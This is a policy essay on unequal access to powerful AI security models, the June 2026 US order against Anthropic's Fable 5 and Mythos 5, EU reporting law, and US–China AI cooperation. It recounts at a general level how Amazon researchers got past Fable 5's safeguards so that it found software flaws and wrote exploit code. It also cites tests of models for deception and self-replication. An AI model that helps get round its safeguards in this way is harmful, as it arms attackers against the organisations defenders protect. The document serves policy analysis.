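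However, nobody outside the Nairobi bank will look for flaws in its payment system. JPMorganChase can use Mythos to search the code its own engineers wrote, but the Nairobi bank cannot. An organisation with access can also protect itself sooner from flaws in shared software. If it finds a flaw in a common library, it can switch off the affected feature at once, while everyone else waits for the patch.

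A project like this can help the outsider and still leave it at a disadvantage, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each bank starts with 60 serious flaws in shared software and 40 in its own code. Suppose Mythos finds three-quarters of the flaws in any code it examines, and every flaw found is repaired.

| | Flaws at the start | Left in shared software | Left in its own code | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
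| Bank with access | 100 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Bank without access | 100 | 15 | 40 | 55 |

The Nairobi bank is much safer than before. But if criminals get a similar model a year later, the bank will have more than twice as many flaws for them to find as its American competitor, and they may target it for that reason.

Anthropic has tried to narrow this gap by sharing some of its elicitation methods. In May, it offered qualifying customers the instructions and software tools that partners had used with Mythos, so that security teams could get more out of models already on sale. Anthropic says those models can find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. The Nairobi bank could therefore have found some of its 40 flaws without Mythos.

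### Which countries got access

| Stage in 2026 | Who had access | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 organisations, mostly American | Indian companies and, as far as senior European banking sources knew, all European banks |
| June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | No African or Latin American country was on the reported list |
| October | Security teams that apply and pass Anthropic's checks | Teams that do not qualify |

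Banks outside the United States noticed the inequality first. Five large American banks had access to Mythos or reportedly had it, according to Starling Trust, which cited Reuters. Britain got its chance sooner than most countries. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ready to Offer Mythos to British Banks* noted that Anthropic was reportedly ready to offer the model to British banks by 16 April. In May, UC Today's *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Financial Security Fears* reported that several unnamed governments and institutions had asked Anthropic for access or detailed briefings. Regulators worried that their banks faced a threat they could not assess for themselves.

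The Indian government campaigned openly for early access to Mythos, negotiating with Washington and Anthropic. Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* quoted the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, comparing the danger to "a threat of war". According to Esrot's *India fintechs scramble for access to Anthropic Mythos*, payment companies also approached Anthropic directly, and the head of One97 Communications said Anthropic had asked what his company would do with the model.

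Nasscom, which represents India's software industry, argued that flaws could set off failures across borders, so a global defence had to include Indian technology firms (The Mainstream's *India seeks early access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI to strengthen cyber defence*). This appeal to other countries' self-interest gave India a stronger claim than need alone, because Indian firms run computer systems for clients around the world. India also asked Anthropic to host Claude models in India, because officials did not want banks and telephone networks to depend on foreign servers (Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*).

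On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, many in industries such as power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) did not list them or their countries. Press reports collected in ComplexDiscovery's *Glasswing widens* named eight European countries (Switzerland, Sweden, Spain, the Netherlands, Italy, Germany, France and Belgium) and six others (India, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Anthropic spoke of more than 15 countries, so at least two are missing from these 14, one of them presumably the United States. After months of lobbying, India won places for fewer than ten organisations, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026).

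Later in June, a US export order interrupted foreign access, and the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its place (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). By July, India's IT ministry had begun testing critical code with other companies' models while still asking for Mythos 5, a newer version (Trilegal, *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, 2026).

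Some countries were much further from getting access to Mythos because they first had to ask for the ordinary product. *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026) describes how people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo could not officially use any version of Claude until September 2026, when the government announced that the service was available after "official outreach" to Anthropic. Neither the government nor Anthropic explained what had changed.

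Access has since widened. In August, Anthropic began offering some of Mythos 5's abilities through other security companies' products and set up a $35 million fund, paid in credits, to help open-source developers fix flaws. Thailand, which was not on the June list, learned of this from a public announcement that its computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, passed on in *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

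In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to qualifying security teams. The lowest is for defensive work, the middle one adds authorised test attacks, and the highest has the fewest safeguards. In a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cyberattack tasks, the safeguards blocked 46 at the lowest level and none at the middle one. The Nairobi bank could now apply, but what it could test would depend heavily on the level it got.

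### The complaint about fairness and the case for a small circle

Tuhu Nugraha, an Indonesian analyst, set out the excluded countries' complaint in *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma*, published in Modern Diplomacy. Nugraha argues that poorer countries have less information and less time to prepare for a dangerous capability, and no part in deciding what counts as harm or how much risk is acceptable. Yet their public institutions may be the first to suffer, because their defences are weaker.

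Governments without access did get a general warning. Anthropic announced Mythos publicly before putting it on general sale, and ministers in excluded countries started preparing within weeks. But they lacked the means to find out which of their own systems were at risk, whereas many of the first partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

Anthropic replies that wide access would also have armed attackers. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the restriction as a way to give the software industry time to prepare. Some of those left waiting for access agreed. TechCentral reported that Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, told journalists that everyone was trying to get access but that it was right to limit it for now.

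Each new partner also gives intruders another way in. According to ComplexDiscovery, the technology analyst Carmi Levy raised this concern about the June expansion and pointed to two earlier breaches involving the model. At the 1 per cent annual risk per recipient assumed earlier for the bird flu papers, growing from 50 organisations to 200 would raise the yearly chance of at least one breach from about 40 to 87 per cent. A breach would be easier to contain than a leak of those papers would have been, because the model stays on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. Anthropic can close a stolen account, but the thief would still know about any flaws they had already found.

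These risks justify keeping the group small, but they don't determine who should be in it. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of the new ones a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible with few accounts, because a repair by a large software maker reaches all its customers. But it puts small countries at a disadvantage unless they have companies with users abroad, since even a power company that served every home in Kenya would reach fewer than 100 million people.

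But size alone cannot explain the reported list. Brazil and Nigeria each have more than 200 million people, so a national payment or identity system in either country could meet the test. New Zealand and Switzerland are far smaller, though their companies may have many foreign customers. TechCrunch, quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, described the countries on the list as "friendly to the U.S." Anthropic wrote in April that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Without a published list of partners or reasons for rejecting applicants, an excluded government cannot tell whether its place went to a more important software maker or to a closer American ally.

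Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be the best place for this work. Such a body could apply the 100-million test openly and hear appeals without admitting more organisations. This would address much of the complaint about selection with little loss of security. It would need Anthropic's consent, because excluded countries have nothing like Indonesia's virus samples to use as leverage.

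Nugraha proposes that poorer countries build their own shared early-warning system and bargain as a group. Countries that all lack access would have few undisclosed flaws to warn one another about, but they could still report attacks on their networks. They could also share the cost of searching common government software for flaws, using the models they can buy. India has started doing such searches alone.

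## The June 2026 US order and Europe's loss of access

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Before the order, American officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They did not consult allied governments, which lost access to both models without notice.

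### From release to restoration

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic shuts down both models worldwide |
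| 14 June | The European Commission warns that such measures should not discriminate against partners |
| 26 June | The US government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The US government lifts the export controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, while foreign partners still wait for Mythos 5 |

The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials that week, according to a Reuters source quoted in Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*.

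Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an Anthropic source as saying the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. The formal order arrived shortly after 5 p.m. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the order to require Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, and warned of criminal and civil penalties.

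Britain asked for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* repeated the *Telegraph*'s claim that there was "zero chance" of one. The claim came from a single unnamed source, though some later reports presented it as the US government's answer. Britain's national AI institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but Britain received no visible favour in return.

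The first easing of the order restored access only for Americans. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, according to *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post.

### The security case and Anthropic's reply

The US government did not publish its reasons. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Reuters described a general worry that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could misuse powerful models. Fortune (2026) summarised another outlet's report that officials suspected Chinese access to Mythos, but that outlet could not determine what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

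David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave a more limited reason. According to Business Recorder, he wrote that officials had acted "reluctantly" because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. In his account, the order was meant to force a repair. The Decoder reported that a source quoted by Axios thought the wider quarrel between Anthropic and the government mattered more than the risk.

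Anthropic replied that the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. One was the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, so a Chinese attacker would not have needed Fable 5 for this. Anthropic was defending its own product with its own tests, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate. *The New York Times* reported that some of the officials involved later considered the report misleading, because an OpenAI model already on sale had the same abilities.

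However, Anthropic's first account was incomplete. On 12 June, the company described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and it mentioned the exploit code only later. Officials also had to decide within hours and could not know whether a narrow bypass would lead to a broader one. That uncertainty could justify a short pause, but it is a weaker reason for keeping a model off the market for nearly three weeks.

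In response to the finding, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier was applied for customers everywhere, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before.

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed measure of how serious a bypass is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one based on four criteria:

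- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn the bypass into an attack
- how easily someone could learn the technique.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first criterion. But developers would benefit from low scores, so governments would need to run the comparison tests themselves before relying on the scores.

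### Nationality as a measure of threat

Allies objected most strongly to whom the order covered. Christakis pointed out in *The Anthropic episode* that the order barred a French or British expert defending a hospital but not an American cybercriminal. A former US official told *The New York Times* that it was "absurd" to let China buy advanced AI chips while stopping Canadians in the United States from using a leading model. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Within a week, more than 100 American and allied security experts had signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the restrictions.

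Nationality is a useful filter only if most dangerous users are foreign and cannot get around it. A hostile intelligence service is well equipped to steal an American's account or recruit someone who has one, while an allied hospital will obey the rule and lose access.

Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble, thinks the order treated foreigners differently from Americans because of the law officials used, not because they wanted to cut off Europe. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, but gives officials no obvious power over Americans' use of a model at home. He found no alternative that officials could have used as quickly. Emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is designed to direct production, not to recall a product. Before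 issuing the order, officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone.

This explanation fits the first two weeks, when Americans lost the models too, but it does not explain why only American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. The order allowed foreign access with government approval, so officials could have approved British or European defenders at the same time and chose not to.

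### Whether ENISA already had access

Several accounts say that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was among the organisations that lost access to Mythos. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) listed ENISA among the organisations Anthropic had shared the model with. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that the order cut off ENISA and NATO, but the same article said ENISA had still been in talks only days earlier.

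The more detailed reports show that ENISA had been offered access to Mythos but had not received it before the order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) first reported the offer on 1 June. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* then cited an ENISA source who said that access had "not yet been confirmed", and a person close to the talks who said the two sides still had to agree on terms and security. Techzine reported that, around the time of the order, Anthropic told ENISA that access was no longer possible. When Anthropic and ENISA met on 18 June, they were still discussing whether and how ENISA could join, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*.

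The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). The US order explains only part of the delay, because the government had lifted it more than two months earlier. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes the rest to long negotiations over what kind of access ENISA would get. ENISA may use the model only for defence, and it did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1. An insider said the British institute did not have that version either.

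OpenAI gave ENISA access much faster, within about a week of releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

### What European law requires developers to report

Anthropic could decide whether to admit ENISA to its programme, but it must obey EU law if it sells a model in Europe. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires those developers to test their models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

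A code of practice, published in 2025, spells out how developers can meet these duties. It is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Together, the Act and the code produce several kinds of report to the Commission, mostly through its AI Office:

| What a developer reports | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|
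| A model has passed the computing threshold, or will do so | Within two weeks of knowing | Act |
| The model's risks, test results and safeguards | By its release in the EU, or up to 15 business days later if the developer first sends an interim report | Code |
| New evidence that seriously weakens the case for the model's safety | In an updated report | Code |
| The model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days of learning of it | Code |
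| Its involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach | Within 5 days of learning of it | Code |
| Its involvement in a death | Within 10 days of learning of it | Code |

A dangerous-capability finding would normally reach the AI Office in the second of these reports. If American evaluators discovered eight weeks before release that Heron, the fictional model, could take over a power company's network, the AI Office might not get the details until release day. If the developer sold Heron only in the United States, it would have no EU release to report on.

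EU regulators are less certain to learn of a safeguard bypass discovered after release. The Amazon finding had harmed nobody, so it probably did not count as a serious incident. Anthropic would have had to update its report if the bypass seriously weakened its safety case, but the company considered the bypass minor. The US government, however, thought the finding serious enough to take the model off the market.

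### What the Commission can demand and pass on

The Commission gained its full enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can require a developer to hand over documents and answer questions. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model. To do so, it can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts. The Commission can then require stronger safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

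The AI Office may struggle to use all of these powers. The Next Web reported that the office began enforcement with a team of 36. The Commission and ENISA are planning a secure testing platform and aim to have it ready by the end of 2026.

ENISA's test of Mythos 5 looks like a separate, voluntary arrangement. The Next Web called it one of the first clear examples of the AI Act at work, but the Commission credited its "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and did not mention a legal demand. ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence, whereas an evaluation under the Act would examine whether the model was too dangerous to sell.

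The Act allows the Commission to pass on some of what it learns. Article 78, as adopted in 2024, protects trade secrets and other confidential information but does not prevent the Commission and member states from exchanging information or issuing warnings. The AI Office must also consult a board of member states' representatives before it evaluates a model. If Heron's developer told the Office that the model could attack power networks, the Office could warn electricity regulators in Poland or Portugal without telling them how the attack would work.

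Sharing with governments outside the EU is harder, because the Commission may exchange confidential information with their regulators only under an agreement that protects it adequately. Kenya could seek such an agreement, but the Act does not entitle it to one, or to a warning without one. The provision refers to regulatory authorities, so it might not cover an intelligence agency or the armed forces.

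### Market access as leverage

Indonesia could bargain in 2007 because laboratories needed its newest viruses. Europe has no comparable supply of AI findings, but developers want to sell to its companies and roughly 450 million people. This is in one respect better leverage than a virus sample, because the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model that is already on sale, while Indonesia could not take back the 2005 strain once companies had it. A developer also cannot replace European customers by selling more in a neighbouring country, as a laboratory might replace one virus with a similar one.

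An example with invented figures shows how US penalties could outweigh European ones. Suppose Heron's developer has annual sales of €40 billion worldwide and annual profits of €2 billion in Europe. Giving the AI Office a full report would cost it €100 million, counting legal work and the risk of a leak. The largest possible fine for refusing is €1.2 billion, so it would comply. But if the US government forbade it to send the report abroad and threatened penalties worth €5 billion, the developer would do better to refuse the AI Office, even if it had to pay the full fine and give up a year of European profit, a total of €3.2 billion.

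Europe's leverage therefore works much better on a reluctant company than on the US government. In June, Anthropic could not have served ENISA without Washington's approval, whatever European law required, so the EU had to take its case to the White House.

Banning a model like Fable 5 would also hurt Europe, because European banks and hospitals would lose a tool for finding their own software flaws while attackers could use it elsewhere. Companies can also choose to keep products out of the EU. According to GMF's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, Apple left its upgraded Siri assistant out of the EU at launch and blamed European competition rules, but the Commission replied that those rules did not prevent a launch. If a developer responded to reporting duties the same way, Europe would get neither the model nor the report.

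ENISA's experience is weak evidence that legal pressure works. While Anthropic was still withholding access to Mythos, a Commission spokesman said that the AI Office would secure it after August, if necessary (IAPP). Anthropic made its offer before the office's powers took effect and delivered less than six weeks after they did. It may have wanted to avoid a formal demand, but the end of the US order and months of negotiation could also explain the timing. The Commission has not said whether the pressure made a difference.

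Allied countries have another source of leverage, closer to Indonesia's. GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control important parts of the supply chain for AI chips, including the most advanced manufacturing equipment. American developers would find these inputs hard to replace, and the US government needs the same countries' help to keep chips from its rivals. But withholding equipment over a software dispute would be an extreme step and would seriously hurt the suppliers. Most poorer countries have neither a large market nor a place in this supply chain.

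### The cost of a finding

South Africa found and reported Omicron, and it bore the loss that followed. In the Fable 5 case, Amazon's researchers made the finding, but Anthropic bore most of the loss. The order therefore gives developers a reason not to share bypasses with partners who might report them to the government, and to let fewer outsiders test their models. It does not discourage companies from reporting flaws in other companies' models, and might encourage them to report flaws in a competitor's.

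Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members exchange safeguard bypasses under a voluntary agreement. Nothing published so far suggests that Amazon got its finding through that exchange. Even so, other members now know that a company can lose its market within days of another company's report.

Anthropic responded by promising the US government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick notice of significant bypasses, and its misuse reports before publication. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to submit bypasses. Anthropic said it hoped this work could become a template for global coordination, but it made no equivalent commitments to allied governments. The order may therefore have increased the flow of findings to Washington while leaving Europe further behind.

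OpenAI also became more closely tied to the US government. On 26 June, it said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It limited the model to a small group of vetted partners and gave officials the partners' details.

A clear legal procedure would make developers less reluctant to share their findings. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process based on technical evidence. If developers knew in advance that they would be given a deadline to fix a minor bypass, and that only a severe one would lead to a recall, they would have less reason to hide the minor ones.

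### The push for European models

The order strengthened calls for Europe to build its own AI. French politicians from the far right to the far left treated it as proof of dangerous dependence, and Jordan Bardella of the National Rally urged support for Mistral, France's leading AI developer. Virkkunen said the order showed the need for "technological sovereignty". Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, called it a clear case of an American "kill switch". Christakis rejected that description but agreed that one government's decision had made the models unavailable worldwide.

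It is harder to show that the order changed European policy than that it changed the mood. The EU's Technological Sovereignty Package, which aims to expand data centres and reduce reliance on foreign suppliers, appears to predate the order. A Commission action plan followed in July, but its main measures on advanced models concern testing them and getting secure access to them. These measures would better prepare Europe to use American models but would not replace those models.

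An order like the one in June could not restrict a leading European model that did not depend on American cloud services. Such a model would also give Europe findings of its own to exchange, but their value would depend on how close the model was to the frontier. If it were a year behind, American evaluators would already know most of what its tests could reveal.

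## Sharing between rivals: the United States and China

In June 2026, the US government cut off its allies' access to two American AI models. In September, it agreed with China, its main rival in AI, to set up a channel for alerts about AI incidents. The two governments have put little of their cooperation in writing, and what they have published does not mention dangerous-capability findings.

### What the two governments have agreed

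China's president, Xi Jinping, visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's list of results, reprinted in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains both promises in almost the same words.

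The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later described wider plans. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

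| Subject | Evidence of agreement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Both governments' September texts | A list of what they will exchange |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments' September texts | A definition of an incident and a procedure for handling alerts |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent's speech before the Shenzhen meeting | A published commitment |
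| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's account after the meeting | A written text and an explanation of how it would work |

Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported, though, that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That is consistent with Bessent's version but much less specific.

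Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. By 17 November, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Without a definition of "incident," it is unclear whether the channel covers capability findings. Most definitions would exclude a test result like that of Heron, the fictional model, because the test harmed nobody. The dialogue on "risks" is broad enough to include such a result, but neither side has promised to disclose one. Exchanging testing methods might help China examine its own models without revealing what American evaluators had found.

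Even a channel with vague rules could be useful if officials practise using it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. An alert from an unfamiliar official could look like a bluff or a test of how the other side would respond.

The two governments have some experience to build on. They held a dedicated AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recount in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. That November, their leaders agreed to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons under human control. Each government could make that promise without revealing anything about its AI models, but a warning about a dangerous capability would require it to disclose something.

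### What Chinese developers and institutes publish

Chinese organisations have published both safety promises and test results. In 2024, a think tank under China's industry ministry released voluntary safety commitments, and Bucknall and colleagues cite its announcement that a first group of 17 companies had signed. A foreign government can learn from such a commitment what a developer intends to do, but not what its tests have found.

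The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, went further in July 2025. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports tests of Chinese and American models for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. The laboratory set a "yellow line" as an early warning for each risk and a "red line" for danger it considered intolerable.

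No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Models have become far more capable since, so the report is now more useful as evidence of what a Chinese institute will disclose than as a guide to current risks.

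DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, included safety tests in its September 2025 *Nature* paper on its R1 model. It acknowledged that jailbreaks could make the model produce dangerous content and that others could weaken its protections by training it further. The account was frank, but the public had been able to download the model since January.

American evaluators can test many of China's best models without China's help because the models are open-weight. CAISI, the US national AI institute, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in the same month as the *Nature* paper. Chinese evaluators cannot download the leading American models, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in China. China therefore has more to gain from exchanging findings about released models, while the United States would gain more from hearing about unreleased Chinese models. The Chinese government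 has not promised to share anything about those.

### Where cooperation is least risky

Bucknall and colleagues looked for areas of AI safety research in which rivals could work together without endangering themselves. They name four risks:

- **Advancing dangerous capabilities everywhere.** Research meant to make models safer can also make them more capable or easier to put into use.
- **Helping the rival more.** A country that is behind might learn techniques that the leader already has, and so reduce the leader's advantage.
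- **Exposing other secrets.** To estimate how badly an AI attack could damage a power grid, researchers may need to know how the grid works and where it is weak.
- **Creating openings for harm.** A partner could hide a backdoor, a secret means of access, in software that both sides use.

They then compare four areas of research. They prefer verification, which means checking claims about an AI system or its hardware, and shared protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents. They consider joint infrastructure and model evaluations harder, though not impossible.

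The case for verification is that it lets one side confirm a specific claim without learning much else. If China promised not to train any model above a certain size, inspectors would need to measure how much computing power a data centre had used, but would not need to see the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed foreign surveillance flights over members' territory but limited how much detail the sensors could record.

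Verification still carries some danger. An inspector could learn about a data centre's security while measuring its computers. A country that helped design the measuring equipment could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such equipment in public and paying people who find faults in it. That should make a deliberate weakness harder to hide, although one could still go unnoticed.

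Shared protocols are less risky because rivals can write them using what both already know. The United States and China could agree on what counts as an AI incident and which facts an alert should contain without discussing any particular model. They could also agree on general standards for protecting model weights from theft, as long as neither revealed its own security arrangements. But governments sometimes use standards to favour their own companies, so these talks could become a contest for commercial advantage.

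Evaluations are harder to share safely because a good test can show a rival how to improve its models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step," which improved its performance on many tasks. A newer elicitation technique might help China use a dangerous ability as well as detect it. Tests for false or biased content are safer to share, as is research on making tests more reliable.

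The ranking concerns risk, and Bucknall and colleagues do not try to measure the benefits of cooperation in each area, which limits how far the ranking can guide an agreement on findings. Verification and protocols are relatively safe partly because they transfer little new knowledge, but a government that wants a warning about Heron needs new knowledge. Protocols would still help with the incident channel because it lacks a shared definition.

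Rivals have sometimes shared sensitive technology when one side's lack of it endangered both. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Some AI safeguards might also be simple enough to explain without revealing a dangerous capability, but a working method for making a model attack a power network would reveal one.

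### A bargain between a leader and a laggard

The United States might also offer China technology in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, uses game theory to examine when such a bargain could hold without anyone to enforce it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. (Trager is also one of Bucknall's co-authors.)

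The model has two players, a leader and a laggard. Each has a stock of ordinary AI knowledge, counted in units. Further research may eventually produce "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race, but neither player knows how many more discoveries it will take. Each round has four steps:

1. Each player decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A player that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident or other failure that harms both players.
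3. If a discovery goes beyond everything known so far, it may turn out to be the breakthrough.
4. The player with more knowledge decides how much to share.

Each unit of knowledge produces a benefit every round, which goes entirely to one player if only that player has the unit and is split equally if both do. After the breakthrough, the winner gains a further amount each round and the loser suffers a continuing loss.

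Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If either player breaks the bargain, sharing ends for good. The two then race or, in some versions, the laggard gives up once it falls too far behind.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, each unit is worth 0.9 per round. If the leader has 12 units and the laggard has 10 of the same 12, they split the value of those 10 and get 4.5 each. The leader gets another 1.8 from the two units that only it has, for a total of 6.3.

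The leader now makes a discovery. Its total rises to 7.2 if it keeps everything to itself, but only to 6.75 if it honours the bargain by giving the laggard an older unit. Sharing therefore leaves the leader 0.45 worse off per round. In return, it avoids an average loss of 0.25 per round from failures caused by the laggard's research, as well as the risk that the laggard will win. That risk is serious because the winner gains 1 per round while the loser loses 4, a difference of 5.

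The laggard also has a reason to accept. It saves 1 per round on research and another 0.25 from failures it would have caused itself, and it still receives new knowledge. But it gives up its chance of winning, which depends on how far behind it is. In this example, a player doing research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery each round, and a discovery at the frontier has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough. Those settings imply the following chances that the laggard would win a race:

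| Gap under the bargain | If the laggard starts the race | If the leader keeps a discovery and the race follows | Does the bargain hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 35% | 24% | No, the laggard prefers to race |
| 2 units | 24% | 17% | Yes |
| 3 units | 17% | 12% | No, the leader prefers to stop sharing |

The laggard's chances are lower in the third column because the leader has widened the gap by one unit before the race begins. At a gap of one, the laggard is close enough to gamble on overtaking. At a gap of three or more, the leader has so little to fear from a race that it stops giving away knowledge. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the gap must be neither too small nor too large.

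The effect does not always occur. If ordinary AI knowledge is worth little, a distant laggard may give up on its own. If it is worth a great deal, there may be no suitable gap, because the laggard wants to make its own discoveries and the leader wants to keep the benefits of its lead.

High stakes can make the bargain easier. When Stafford and Trager reduced the loser's loss in their model from 4 to 1, the laggard was willing to give up the race at any gap, but the leader no longer feared losing enough to share. The US government considers the stakes high. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) quotes Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. In the model, that belief could make a leader more willing to bargain with a close rival, but a rival that held the same belief would be less willing to stop.

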